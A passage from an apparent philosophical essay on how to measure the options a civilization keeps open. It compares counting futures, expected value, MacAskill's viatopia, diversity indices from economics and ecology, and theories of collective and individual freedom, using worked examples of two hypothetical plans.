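The third reading doesn't count the takeover as a catastrophe, because a dictator who acted as well as possible would step down. Greaves rejects the reading for this reason. Many of the scenarios that worry people are catastrophes because nobody expects humanity to follow the best policy. Carlsmith similarly objects to calling a future "open" without asking how likely it is. A totalitarian regime could choose an excellent future only in the sense that Carlsmith could choose to jump out of a window, which is possible but unlikely.

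Greaves, however, wants a definition of catastrophe, and someone who instead wants to know how much choice remains might prefer the third reading. Convergence Analysis distinguishes losing humanity's potential from keeping it and never using it well. The third reading preserves this distinction, since an asteroid that destroyed most of the world's resources would lower the score, while foolish decisions that people could still reverse would not. But the third reading is no more neutral than expected value, because applying it requires a standard for acting well.

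Greaves concludes that, on a proper understanding of "potential", defining existential catastrophe as a loss of potential amounts to defining it as a loss of expected value. Carlsmith is less satisfied with expected value, because bad news can lower it. If we learned that the universe was much smaller than we had thought, the expected value of the future might fall sharply, and by that definition the discovery would be an existential catastrophe.

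Greaves has a good way to distinguish losing value from learning that less was possible. Suppose astronomers think the universe is equally likely to have room for a future worth 100 or for one worth only 10, so the expected value is 55. If they discover that it is the smaller kind, the expected value drops to 10, a fall of 82%, even though the discovery didn't shrink the universe. Greaves prefers to ask what would happen if an event occurred, without changing our view of anything the event doesn't cause, a method she calls counterfactual imaging. By this test the discovery leaves the expected value at 55, while a takeover that causes a dictatorship still lowers it. People who count futures need to be equally careful, because a civilization that learns it could never have reached another galaxy has a shorter list than before but hasn't lost an option.

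Expected value has a more serious difficulty with futures that are worse than extinction. If the dictatorship involves 20 units of suffering and the flourishing future involves 100 units of happiness, and the two kinds of unit matter equally, the expected value before the takeover is 50 − 10 = 40. MacAskill estimates that bads such as suffering deserve roughly four to ten times as much weight as goods such as happiness. At four times the weight, the expected value is 50 − 40 = 10. At ten times, it is 50 − 100 = −50, and the civilization would be better off extinct. So whether extinction would be a loss can depend on a weight that thoughtful people disagree about.

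### Describing dystopias without judging them

Perhaps people could exclude dystopias by describing them instead of calling them bad. Greaves calls a value-free definition "purely descriptive", and reports that Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord both see possible advantages in defining existential catastrophe this way. Such a definition might make scientists, who often discourage openly evaluative language, more willing to consider the subject. It would also work differently when people disagree about values.

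Greaves doubts that either advantage is decisive. Scientists can study a particular danger, such as a regime that uses AI to make itself permanent, without using the word "catastrophe". People with different values who share a descriptive definition will agree on which events are catastrophes but disagree about how bad they are. If they share an evaluative definition, they will agree on how bad catastrophes are but disagree about which events qualify. Greaves sees no clear reason to prefer either disagreement.

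The descriptive version seems better for a count of futures. The rule "leave out any future in which one unelected government rules for ever" gives plans A and B three futures each, and an admirer of dictators can check that count. Under the rule "leave out bad futures", the admirer and an opponent of dictators would get different totals, so they couldn't agree on each plan's score.

The rule is still not neutral, because its author chose it believing that such governments are bad. Greaves makes the more general point that people who replace evaluative language with a description rely on their own values and factual beliefs to pick one that they think fits the important cases. Someone with different beliefs may think the description fits badly. The rule about unelected governments would exclude a world under a permanent but kindly guardian, and admit one in which elected governments torture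 a minority.

One of Greaves's examples shows how even an innocent-looking condition can admit a future nobody wants. A sadist creates an astronomical number of people in the 21st century and tortures them all. They outnumber everyone expected to live after 2200, but they have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal. In expected value, this could be as bad as extinction. Greaves says that people might still want to exclude it from the definition of existential catastrophe by requiring permanent losses, since the realistic cases all involve them. That would be a sensible way to focus attention, but an option metric that admitted every future with a good enough ending would count this one as worth keeping.

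### The case for keeping unwanted futures

The best reason to keep unwanted futures on the list is that people have often been wrong about what to want. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill observes that philosophers and novelists since Plato have described scores of supposed utopias that look dystopian today. People have presumably also dreaded futures that would look good today. Many Europeans in 1500 would have been horrified by a society with no established church, and might have ruled it out for ever with a clear conscience if they could.

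People today also disagree about which futures are unacceptable, so it matters who draws up the list. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) recommend using a diverse range of approaches and deliberative democratic processes to study human futures and catastrophe under moral uncertainty. That is a reason not to leave the list to a few specialists. A wider group would correct some of the specialists' biases, but it would still include only people alive today.

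Wrongly excluding a future from the count could also be very hard to undo. As with a vote on which futures are reasonable, the score won't fall if a plan closes a future that today's judges have excluded, and later generations can't get that future back. If an unwanted future is counted and stays open, they can still reject it.

This is a strong argument for giving unwanted futures some weight, but not for giving each of them a full point. In *Better Futures*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a flourishing future is a narrow target. If they are right, a plain count will consist mostly of futures that miss it. Suppose 10 of a civilization's 1,000 possible futures look good. One plan keeps 900 futures open but none of those ten, and another keeps 100 open, including all ten. The plain count favours the first plan by 900 to 100. If the ten really are good, the first plan has the larger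 expected number of good futures only when each of the other futures has more than about a 1.2% chance of being good. At 2%, for example, the expected number is 18 under the first plan and 11.8 under the second.

The first plan is even worse than this comparison suggests, because mistakes about value tend to be correlated. Someone who is wrong about whether machines can feel will misjudge every future that contains feeling machines. If there is a 2% chance that all the bad-looking futures are good and a 98% chance that none of them is, the expected numbers stay the same. But the first plan now has a 98% chance of leaving no good future open, while the second is certain to leave at least one. The second plan is therefore the better choice for anyone who keeps futures open as insurance.

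The argument also assumes that later generations will be able to turn a future down. They could turn down scattered villages by leaving if they disliked living there. A permanent dictatorship is more likely to happen to them without their choosing it. Most people see it as a danger rather than an opportunity, and would want a plan that removes the possibility to score higher. The plain count lowers the score by one, and a count that excludes dictatorships leaves it unchanged.

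Even people who don't judge a dictatorship to be bad can sometimes have a reason to prevent it, because it would close every other future. Suppose the dictatorship in plan A has a probability p of taking over within a century, and nothing else closes any futures in that time. The expected number of open futures at the end of the century is then 4 − 3p. If people rule out the dictatorship now, the number will be 3. So prevention leaves more futures open on average if p is greater than 1/3. With 101 futures on the list instead of four, that threshold would fall to 1%.

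This reasoning doesn't depend on any view about what life under a dictator would be like. It fits the insurance argument well, since a permanent regime would stop people from correcting their mistakes. But it would count equally against any other arrangement that people can't undo, including a federation with an unamendable constitution and the last stage of Ord's plan.

Preventing an unwanted future can also make the remaining futures worse. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a strong world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, which would make the future 5% less valuable at all times. If a future without this government is worth 100, refusing it gives an expected value of 0.99 × 100 = 99, and accepting it gives 95. Bostrom's rule of thumb,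 which is to maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, still favours the government. If the risk of extinction were 10%, refusing the government would give 90 and accepting it would give 95, so accepting it would be better. A count that only excludes extinction doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

### Viatopia

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill treats open futures as useful without trying to count them. He argues that we should act as if we had almost no idea what the best feasible futures look like. He recommends aiming for "viatopia", a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they are. He thinks this is plausibly a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral points of view can flourish, many futures are still open, and people make major decisions thoughtfully.

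Forethought's January 2026 essay begins with things that would benefit a society whatever its members' aims, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid war. It then lists five conditions that would help a society steer towards the best states and away from dystopias. One is preserving optionality. The others concern reflection on values, good collective deliberation, fair ways of making decisions, and enough stability to protect these arrangements. MacAskill says the list is provisional and only illustrative.

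The newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, precisely defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and the probabilities are the ones a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign. MacAskill offers variants for people who don't think in terms of expected value. For example, those who deny that value can be measured on a numerical scale could instead require a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one.

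By this definition, the number of open futures doesn't matter in itself. If the best feasible outcome is worth 100, a society with one future left qualifies as long as that future is worth at least 50, while a society with a thousand open futures and an expected value of 30 does not. MacAskill wants options because he expects them to help people find and reach something good, so a future that nobody would have reason to choose adds nothing.

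The section of *Better Futures* on keeping our options open starts with preventing autocracy. Doing so removes an option from a plain count of futures, but it matters to MacAskill because it protects people's ability to choose among the others.

MacAskill also does not present viatopia as a neutral ideal. In a footnote to the Forethought essay, he connects liberal neutrality, the view that the state should take no position on the moral good, with a rival to viatopia that Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. This approach is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, without any larger picture of where society should go. He thinks it gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together.

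Some practical proposals in this literature come close to being neutral. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that major treaties should lapse unless governments reauthorize them, and that a temporary ban should stop anyone from claiming resources in space too early. Governments can keep renewing an expiring treaty, so it leaves open nearly every future that a permanent treaty would, plus others. When one set of futures contains another, dividing the futures differently can't reverse their ranking. The containment here is only approximate, because some futures are possible only if people believe that a commitment will last. A country might give up its weapons under a permanent guarantee but not under one that expires in ten years. Still, governments can see the advantage of an expiry date without agreeing on which futures are dystopias.

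One reader of Forethought's newsletter objected to the word "we", arguing that most people are unwilling or unable to discuss where humanity should go, and that expecting a useful consensus is itself a kind of utopianism. If that is right, a civilization could have many open futures and no way of choosing among them, which would make the options worth much less as insurance.

Another reader asked whether society should aim for viatopia "all the way down", never settling on a final answer even after eons. This would avoid the risk of choosing a future that only seems excellent. But permanent openness is also a particular future, and it isn't neutral either. Someone who thinks humanity should eventually commit itself to God, or to a single just constitution, would see a civilization that never commits as a failure.

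In a longer reply, charbel raphael proposes local experiments with different visions of a good society, a budget for urgent problems, and viatopia as a shared culture. The reply also sketches principles for organizations that build superintelligence, including one to preserve optionality, meaning to avoid irreversible lock-in. The local experiments are a promising way to deal with unwanted futures. A few thousand volunteers could try a way of life that everyone else considers dystopian, and if they are free to leave, the rest of the world can learn from the result at little risk. This might work for the scattered villages, but not for a global dictatorship, which can't be tried locally.

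Neither this reply nor MacAskill's essay gives a way to measure optionality. MacAskill writes of "a wide variety of futures", and a civilization would hardly have that if it could choose only among a thousand federations that differed only in their capitals.

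## The case for counting variety instead of number

A plain count scores a thousand federations that differ only in their capitals 250 times as high as four completely different ways of life. People who find this absurd may want a metric that measures how varied the options are, without weighting them by their worth. Economists and ecologists have proposed several such measures, all of which require someone to judge which options resemble each other.

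### Why near-duplicates should add little

Suppose a traveller can reach a city only by blue car. Adding either a red car or a train would raise the number of options from 1 to 2, but the train seems to add far more choice. Pattanaik and Xu used this example against the axiom of independence in their own theorem. Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, cite an older version of the idea from Thomas Aquinas, who held that an angel is more valuable than a stone, but that two angels are not therefore more valuable than an angel and a stone.

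Garnett rejects the view that variety matters only because it affects how much each option is worth. The freedom to eat beans is worth less than usual to someone who has eaten nothing else for a month, but collectors often value an item more because they already own similar ones. More importantly, the reasons for keeping options open without judging them are also reasons to want variety. If travelling by blue car turns out to be a mistake, a train is a much better backup than a red car.

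Garnett also imagines a state that recognizes only heterosexual marriage but issues the licences in many fonts and layouts. Its citizens have many marriage options, but they can't learn from neighbours who live differently, and those who want another kind of marriage can't have one. Similarly, a civilization might have a thousand possible world federations to choose from that differ only in their capitals. If world government itself is a mistake, every one of those options makes it.

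### Groups and distances

In 2000, Pattanaik and Xu proposed a rule that needs only a yes-or-no judgement about whether two options are similar. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002) explain it in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*. We sort the options into as few groups as possible, so that any two options in the same group are similar, and then count the groups. The two cars together score 1, and the red car and the train together score 2. If the three federations are similar to each other and no other futures are, plan A scores 2 and plan B scores 3.

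Grouping similar futures differs from merging duplicates, because similarity doesn't always carry over from one pair to the next. A world federation may be similar to a loose league of states, and the league to a network of independent cities, even though the federation and the cities are not similar. The federation and the cities need separate groups, but the league can join either one, so including it doesn't increase the count.

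Like the plain count, the rule is supported by a theorem. Pattanaik and Xu kept the axiom that all one-option sets tie. They replaced strict monotonicity with the condition that adding an option to a set of similar options increases variety only if the new option is dissimilar to at least one of them. They also replaced independence with a condition about merging sets. Only the count of groups satisfies all three conditions.

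A yes-or-no judgement of similarity ignores how much options differ, though. Van Hees objects that if a blue train counts as dissimilar to both a red bus and a glass of red wine, the train and the bus would offer as much choice as the train and the wine.

A richer approach ranks pairs of options by how dissimilar they are, then compares sets by their most dissimilar pair. Bervoets and Gravel derive this rule from three axioms but acknowledge its main weakness. If walking and taking the train are the two most dissimilar ways to travel, the rule treats a person who can do only those two as having as much variety as one who can also cycle or drive. In van Hees's political example, a country that permits only the most extreme opinions on the left and right ties with one that also permits every opinion in between. If the Nairobi federation and the dictatorship are the most dissimilar of the six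 futures, plan A wins, and would still win if it lost its other two federations.

The economist Martin Weitzman proposed a measure in 1992 that uses exact distances. In its simple form, we start with one option and add the others one at a time. Each new option raises the score by its distance from the nearest option already in the set. Suppose a single option scores 0, the federations are 0.1 apart, and the dictatorship is 1 away from each of them. Plan A scores 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. Plan B scores 2 if its futures are all 1 apart, and 1 if they are all 0.5 apart.

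But the total can depend on the order in which we add the options. Place the independent cities, the loose league and the federation on a line, with a distance of 1 between neighbours and 2 between the two ends. Adding them from one end to the other gives 1 + 1 = 2. Adding the two ends first and then the league gives 2 + 1 = 3. Nehring and Puppe, in *Diversity*, report that the two largest distances among any three options must be equal for the order never to matter. Evolutionary trees have this property, since a human and a chimpanzee are equally distant relatives of a trout, but there is no obvious reason why political systems would have it.

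Weitzman also gave a more general formula. Bossert and colleagues found that it ranks sets the same way as a simple procedure, which repeatedly removes the option closest to the others, records its distance from the nearest one left, and adds up the distances once only one option remains. This gives the cities, the league and the federation a score of 3. But the federation then adds 1 to a set containing only the league, and 2 to a set containing both the league and the cities. Nehring and Puppe find this counterintuitive, because a new option should add less variety to a larger set.

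Bervoets and Gravel doubt that people have exact distances to put into such formulas. Most biologists would presumably agree that a bee differs more from a chimpanzee than a salmon does from a trout, but few would say it differs exactly twice as much. People are even less likely to be able to say how many times further a dictatorship is from a federation than Geneva is from Nairobi.

### Van Hees's impossibility results

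Exact distances would not remove every difficulty. Van Hees assumed them and tried to repair the axiom of independence so that what an option adds depends on how far it is from the options already in the set. This requires defining the distance between an option and a whole set. Van Hees tried the distance to the nearest member, the distance to the farthest, a mixture of the two, the average, the sum, and a mixture of the nearest distance and the sum. Each definition led to a contradiction between conditions that look reasonable.

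With the nearest distance, two conditions clash:

- Indifference between no-choice situations: all one-option sets tie.
- Restricted independence: if two sets tie and we add the same option to both, the set that is farther from the new option comes out ahead, and they still tie if it is equally far from both. If one set is already ahead, it stays ahead as long as the new option is at least as far from it as from the other.

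Holidays in Greece lasting one, two, three or four weeks show the problem. By indifference, {1} ~ {4}. If we add the three-week holiday to both sets, it differs by two weeks from the one-week holiday but by only one week from the four-week holiday, so {1, 3} ≻ {3, 4}. If we then add the two-week holiday, its nearest neighbour is one week away in both sets, so the ranking stays the same and {1, 2, 3} ≻ {2, 3, 4}.

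But suppose we add the two-week holiday first. It is farther from {4} than from {1}, so {2, 4} ≻ {1, 2}. The three-week holiday is then one week from its nearest neighbour in both sets, so {2, 3, 4} ≻ {1, 2, 3}, which contradicts the first result.

The same two conditions conflict if we use the farthest distance. If we combine the nearest and farthest distances, indifference conflicts with restricted composition, a stronger condition that also applies when we add different options to the two sets.

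If an option's distance from a set is the sum or average of its distances from the set's members, two other conditions clash. Weak restricted composition requires that when two options could join the same set, the one farther from the set adds more. Insensitivity to small differences requires that an option very close to something in the set never adds more than an option far from everything in it. Suppose someone can choose a holiday of 7 or 21 days, and might gain a third option of either 6 or 14 days. If one day is a small difference and a week is a large one, the 14-day holiday should add at least as much as the 6-day one. But the 6-day holiday has a total distance of 1 + 15 = 16 from the other two, while the 14-day holiday has only 7 + 7 = 14, so weak restricted composition requires the 6-day holiday to add more. The mixture of the nearest distance and the sum fails in the same way when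 there are enough options.

These results count against one way of measuring variety, and van Hees doesn't claim that they rule out all other ways. The contradiction in the first proof probably comes from restricted independence. Adding a two-week holiday to {1, 3} fills a gap, while adding it to {3, 4} extends the range. The condition treats both changes alike because the nearest existing option is one week away in each case. Weitzman's measure avoids the contradiction because it satisfies only a weaker form of independence.

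### Adding up attributes

Another approach is to ask what features the options have, instead of how far apart they are. Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, define the diversity of a set as the sum of the values of all the attributes that its members possess:

v(S) = Σ λ(a), taken over every attribute a that at least one option in S has,

where λ(a) is the weight of attribute a. Each attribute counts once, however many options share it. For example, whales and rhinos are both mammals. Together they score less than the sum of their separate scores, and the difference is the weight of "being a mammal". A whale and a shark lose nothing in this way if no shared attribute has any weight, but they would if someone gave weight to living in the ocean.

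The two plans might score as follows, with invented weights:

| Attribute | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World federation | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A particular capital | 1 each | 3 | 1 |
| Permanent dictatorship | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Local self-rule | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Life in independent cities | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Life in scattered villages | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 13 | 14 |

This rule avoids the problems with distances. The order in which we add options makes no difference, and an option never adds more variety to a set than it would add to a part of that set. The rule reduces to Weitzman's simple formula when the attributes nest inside each other, as "mammal" nests inside "vertebrate".

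It can also detect a loss that pairwise distances miss. Nehring and Puppe construct two sets of four options, describing each option by its answers to four yes-or-no questions. In both sets, any two options differ on exactly two answers, so a measure that uses only the number of differences between pairs can't distinguish the sets. But all four options in the first set share the same answer to one question, while the second set includes both answers to every question. If the shared answer is about whether people can vote, a civilization with the first set may have lost democracy altogether, even though its pairwise distances are the same as in the second.

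The drawback is that someone has to choose the attributes and their weights. Six futures have only 15 pairwise distances but 63 possible attributes, because any group of futures might have something in common. The weights can easily determine the ranking. For example, plan A leads 16 to 15 if each capital has a weight of 2 instead of 1.

### The effective number of futures

Ecologists face a similar problem when they compare the wildlife of two forests, and they often use an index that Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold devised. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015) describes the model behind it, which has three ingredients: a list of species, each species' share of the population, and a similarity for each pair. Let pᵢ be the share of species i and Zᵢⱼ its similarity to species j, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The index comes in different orders, and the index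 of order 2 is

D = 1 / Σ pᵢ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs, including each species paired with itself. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) gives a simple interpretation. The sum is the similarity we should expect between two individuals drawn at random, so it measures a lack of diversity, and its reciprocal measures diversity. A community of three equally common and completely dissimilar species scores 3. If the species were identical, it would score 1. The result is therefore a kind of effective number of species.

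To apply the index to the two plans, give every future in a plan the same share. Suppose plan A's federations are 0.9 similar to each other and the dictatorship is 0 similar to them. The four futures paired with themselves contribute 4 to the total similarity, and the six ordered pairs of different federations contribute 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. Each pair has a weight of 1/16, so

D(A) = 16 / (4 + 5.4) ≈ 1.70.

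If each pair of plan B's three futures has a similarity of 0, then D(B) = 9/3 = 3, and plan B is far ahead. If each pair has a similarity of 0.5, then D(B) = 9 / (3 + 6 × 0.5) = 1.5, and plan A is ahead. The ranking changes at a similarity of about 0.38. The plans themselves don't change, so the judgement about similarity decides which one ranks higher.

Agreement on how far apart the futures are would not settle this either. *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) gives a formula for turning a distance d into a similarity, e^(−ud), where u is a scaling factor. Suppose the federations are 1 unit apart, the dictatorship is 10 units from each of them, and plan B's futures are 4 units apart. Plan B leads about 2.4 to 2.1 if u is 0.5, but plan A leads about 3.3 to 3.0 if u is 2.

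The ranking also depends on the order of the index. A higher order gives more weight to the options that most resemble the rest of the set. With the original similarities for plan A and 0.5 for plan B, plan A leads 1.70 to 1.5 at order 2, but plan B leads 1.5 to 1.43 at infinite order. Nehring and Puppe discuss older indices that use the same parameter without similarities, and complain that nobody has explained what it represents or how to choose its value.

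Unlike species, futures also have no natural shares. An ecologist can find each species' share by counting animals, but a civilization's list includes each future only once. Equal shares, which seem the obvious choice, can make a gain in options look like a loss. A civilization that could choose only between the Nairobi federation and the dictatorship would score 2, and adding the other two federations lowers this to 1.70. The drop makes sense for a measure of how mixed a population is, but it is odd for a measure of choice.

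Equal shares also make the score depend on how finely the list divides the futures. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) lists the properties ecologists want from a diversity index, including that merging two identical species should not change it. The index has this property only if the merged species keeps their combined share. If the three federations were identical, plan A would score 1.6. Merging them into a single future with a share of 3/4 would leave the score at 1.6, but someone who started with a list of two futures and gave each a share of 1/2 would get 2.

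One way to avoid both problems is to use whichever shares make the score highest. Extra options then can't lower the score, because their shares can be set to zero, and splitting a future into identical copies doesn't change it. This makes the index more suitable for comparing sets of options. Plan A's score rises to about 2.07, while plan B still gets 3 or 1.5, so the winner still depends on how similar plan B's futures are.

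### How a horrific future can raise the score

Without the dictatorship, plan A would score only 1.07 at order 2 with equal shares, so most of its variety comes from the future that hardly anyone wants. Suppose a civilization has adopted plan B, whose futures have a similarity of 0.5 to each other, and can add one more future. Another pleasant way of life with a similarity of 0.5 to the others would raise the score from 1.5 to 1.6. A permanent dictatorship with a similarity of 0 to them would raise it to about 2.29.

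The attribute rule can produce the same result, since the dictatorship contributed 5 of plan A's 13 points. A dystopia may add more than a pleasant future because it is so unlike the futures people like. Bossert and colleagues would not regard this as an error, because they treat diversity as only one of several things that may matter about a set and do not equate it with desirability. Their position is reasonable, but it means a civilization can't use variety alone to choose between plans.

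Unattractive futures have some value as insurance, because we may be mistaken about what is good. But a measure of dissimilarity cannot distinguish an unfamiliar good life from an unfamiliar form of torture. Giving a dictatorship less weight because it is bad would make the score more sensible, but only by reintroducing judgements of worth.

### Watanabe's theorem

We cannot avoid choosing which similarities matter by counting every property that two futures share. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that if all properties count alike, any two different things share exactly as many properties as any other two. The result is known as the ugly duckling theorem, because it implies that a duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

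The proof is short if we identify a property with the group of things that have it, as Nehring and Puppe do with attributes. The six futures in the two-plan example can form 2⁶ = 64 groups, including the empty one. Two futures share a property if both belong to its group. Each of the other four futures may be in the group or not, so 2⁴ = 16 groups contain any given pair. The Nairobi federation therefore shares 16 properties with the Geneva federation and 16 with the dictatorship.

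If all 64 properties have a weight of 1, Nehring and Puppe's rule ranks sets exactly as the plain count does. A set scores one point for every group of futures that includes at least one of its members, so a set with k futures scores 64 − 2^(6−k). Plan A gets 60 points and plan B gets 56. The score depends only on k and increases with it. In this framework, anyone who wants variety to change the ranking has to give some properties more weight than others.

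Most of the 64 properties seem silly, such as being "either governed from Nairobi or a dictatorship". Nehring and Puppe argue that "is a mammal and lives in the ocean" is a much more natural attribute than "is a mammal or lives in the ocean", and suggest restricting attributes to families with a suitable structure. This removes many of the silly properties without appealing to any view about what is good. But someone still has to say how much each ordinary property matters, such as "has its capital in Africa" or "holds elections".

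*Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* mentions defining the similarity of two species as the proportion of evolutionary time before they diverged. We could define the similarity of futures in the same way, because two histories are identical until they branch. Suppose a vote next year will decide whether a federation is governed from Nairobi or Geneva, and a dictator might seize the Geneva government three centuries later. A Geneva federation that escaped the dictator would share three more centuries of history with the dictatorship than with the Nairobi federation, so it would count as more similar to the dictatorship. This definition is value-free, but few people who want a varied future would accept that result.

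### Agreeing about similarity, disagreeing about worth

A metric can rest on judgements about what matters and still be neutral between many rival views. Garnett gives two reasons to think measures of variety are neutral in this way. Citing Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees, he says that judgements of worth come from disputed moral outlooks, while judgements of similarity come from widely shared general interests. He adds, citing Eckehard Rosenbaum, that people often divide up the world in the same way and still disagree about which parts are good.

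In Garnett's example, two people who disagree completely about whether abortion should be available can still agree that a choice between two packets of contraceptives is narrower than a choice between contraception and abortion. Similarly, a federalist and a supporter of local independence could agree that the three federations in plan A are very much alike.

Even a biased judgement of variety can be useful. Garnett imagines a dictator who at first permits only what he thinks valuable, and later also permits a wide range of other things. The range is wide only by the dictator's standards, but the change is almost certainly an improvement for people who disagree with him.

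Cote suggests measuring dissimilarity by the probability that a person is not indifferent between two options, or by how strongly people are expected to prefer one to the other. Neither measure indicates which option is better. A survey could estimate both, which is an advantage over asking experts to invent similarities, but it would leave out future generations. And since nearly everyone strongly prefers a federation to a dictatorship, the second measure would make the dictatorship very dissimilar to the federations, so including it would add a lot of variety.

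The defence works best when people share the same interests, as they do with cars and trains. With political futures, people may see finer distinctions among the things they care about. A federalist might rate the three federations as only 0.5 similar because their constitutions would reflect different traditions, and the cities and villages as 0.9 similar because both lack a world government. If all other pairs are 0 similar, plan A scores higher on the index of order 2, 2.29 to 1.88. A supporter of local independence might rate all four of plan A's futures as 0.9 similar, since each has a single government for the whole world, and plan B's futures as completely different. Plan B then scores higher, 3 to 1.08. These two people disagree about similarity partly because they disagree about what is important, so a metric that uses either person's judgements isn't neutral between them.

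### Does physical extent track variety?

Carter hopes to account for variety without judging how similar options are. His measure adds up the physical changes a person could bring about, and he argues that similar options usually add less to this total than dissimilar ones. In his example, as Garnett reports it, the first brand of washing powder makes it possible to wash clothes. A second brand adds little more than the possibility of taking a different box off the shelf, so 21 brands need not provide three times as much freedom as seven.

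Matthew Kramer points out that this conflicts with another part of Carter's theory, which counts combinations of actions. Washing clothes with the first brand and washing them with the second belong to different sets of combinations, so the freedom to wash clothes is counted twice. Carter acknowledged the conflict and blamed "my proposed formula for measuring overall freedom", but kept the claim about variety.

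A better formula might answer Kramer, but Garnett doubts that it would solve the whole problem. He compares a wine list of fifty different varieties with a list of fifty merlots. The first is more varied, yet drinking a bottle of Chianti has much the same physical effects as drinking a bottle of merlot. Cote observes that two pizzerias at opposite ends of an Italian city occupy different regions of space, but eating at one is very like eating at the other. Conversely, someone sitting at a computer can watch a film, mark essays or play chess while hardly moving.

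The same thing could happen with a civilization's futures. Moving the world capital from Geneva to Nairobi would mean building whole districts and relocating many thousands of officials. Abolishing elections might change very little physically, at least at first, because people could keep the same homes and jobs. Carter claims only that physical extent approximates variety. Garnett replies that if variety is what matters, a metric should follow variety wherever the two differ.

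### Combining worth, variety and number

Garnett nevertheless thinks that a metric should include a pure count. He starts from three claims that are hard to hold together:

1. There are good reasons of neutrality for valuing options without judging their worth.
2. The value that options have in this respect depends on how varied they are.
3. Judgements of variety depend on values.

One response is to accept that the metric isn't fully neutral and use variety anyway. Someone who thinks neutrality always comes first could instead ignore variety and rely on number alone. Garnett prefers a compromise in which non-specific value depends on both variety and number. Specific value is a third component, and the weight of each component depends on how strong the reasons for neutrality are.

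The count guards against mistakes about similarity. Suppose today's experts rate the Nairobi and Geneva federations as 0.9 similar, and later generations see an enormous difference between them. A decision that ruled out Nairobi would barely have changed the variety score, but it would have lowered the count by one. Sugden's argument about originality implies that the count offers this protection only if the original list had separate entries for the two capitals.

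Garnett does not propose a formula for combining the three components, and the choice of formula can matter a lot. One option, leaving worth aside, is a weighted average of the plain count and the index of order 2. If plan B's futures are completely dissimilar, plan A scores 4 on the count and 1.70 on the index, while plan B scores 3 on both. Plan A then wins if the count gets more than about 56% of the weight. If plan B's futures are 0.5 similar, plan A is ahead on both measures and wins whatever the weight. In the first case, federalists and supporters of local independence would each have a reason to argue for the weight that favours their plan.

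## Whose options are added up

Garnett's three components, like every measure before them, apply to a single list of options, as though a civilization were one person deciding what to do. But most people control very little of what happens to their civilization. Under a permanent dictatorship, many policies might remain possible, but only the dictator could choose among them. So anyone who wants one number for a civilization has to decide whose options to include and how to combine them.

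### Cohen's locked room

The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined ten people in a locked room with a single key. Anyone can pick up the key and leave, but the door closes for good after one person goes through. Nobody tries, and nobody would stop anyone who did, so each person is free to leave, but the ten are not free to leave together. Cohen was responding to the claim that workers under capitalism are free because any of them could rise out of the working class. He argued that even if each of them could, they couldn't all do it, so they are collectively unfree.

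Schmidt (2020), in *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, compares Cohen's room with an open room that everyone can leave, one after another. If each person's only options are to stay or to leave, adding up individual options gives 10 × 2 = 20 for both rooms. But Cohen's room has 11 possible joint outcomes (either nobody leaves or one of the ten does), while the open room has 2¹⁰ = 1,024, because any combination of people could leave.

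This seems to favour counting joint outcomes, as the two-plan example did. But a count of joint outcomes doesn't show who chooses among them. If a guard decided who could leave the open room, there would still be 1,024 possible outcomes, but none of the ten would have any choice.

Schmidt defends the view that a society's freedom is simply the aggregate of its members' individual freedom. One reason is that people value freedom largely because it lets individuals pursue their own ideas of a good life. Another is that anyone who adds the freedom of groups has to say which groups matter. A person may belong to a social class and a religious community, but also to the group of everyone with the same surname, and even ten people form 1,013 different groups of two or more.

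Someone who counts only individual freedom still has to explain what is wrong with Cohen's room. One suggestion is that people are free to do something only if they could all do it. The philosopher John Gray objected that telephone users aren't unfree just because they can't all make a call at once. Matthew Kramer suggests instead that being free to leave without trapping anyone is worth more than being free to leave by trapping nine people. His answer requires a judgement of worth, and it misses part of the problem. In a case Schmidt describes, nine prisoners are justly convicted and the tenth is innocent. The innocent prisoner could leave with a clear conscience but must first wait two hours, during which any of the others could walk out and lock that prisoner in for life.

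Schmidt's own answer comes from republican theories of freedom, such as Philip Pettit's, which hold that people are less free when others have unchecked power over them, even if nobody uses it. Each person in Cohen's room has that power over the other nine, while a telephone user has hardly any over other callers.

Probabilities explain this more simply. Suppose each person is equally likely to want to stay or to leave, and everyone who wants to leave has an equal chance of reaching the key first. Someone who wants to leave Cohen's room then has about a 20% chance of succeeding, compared with 100% in the open room. Telephone users nearly always get through. Carter similarly replies that a worker who tries to become a property owner is less likely to succeed than an owner who tries to remain one, and has to give up more along the way. However, Cohen stipulates that nobody leaves. If everyone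 were certain of that, the chance of success would be 100% in both rooms. Cohen's room would then have to be worse because of the power that people have over each other, as Schmidt thinks, or the harm they would do by leaving, as Kramer thinks.

### Can the total change?

Hillel Steiner has argued that people can redistribute liberty but never increase or reduce the total. To do anything, a person needs the use of particular things, such as a body, some space and perhaps a tool. On Steiner's view, a person is unfree to do something only if somebody else prevents it by controlling at least one of the things needed. So if one person loses control of a thing, somebody else must have gained it.

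If this is right, nobody can use total liberty to compare plans, because the total is the same under all of them and only its distribution can differ.

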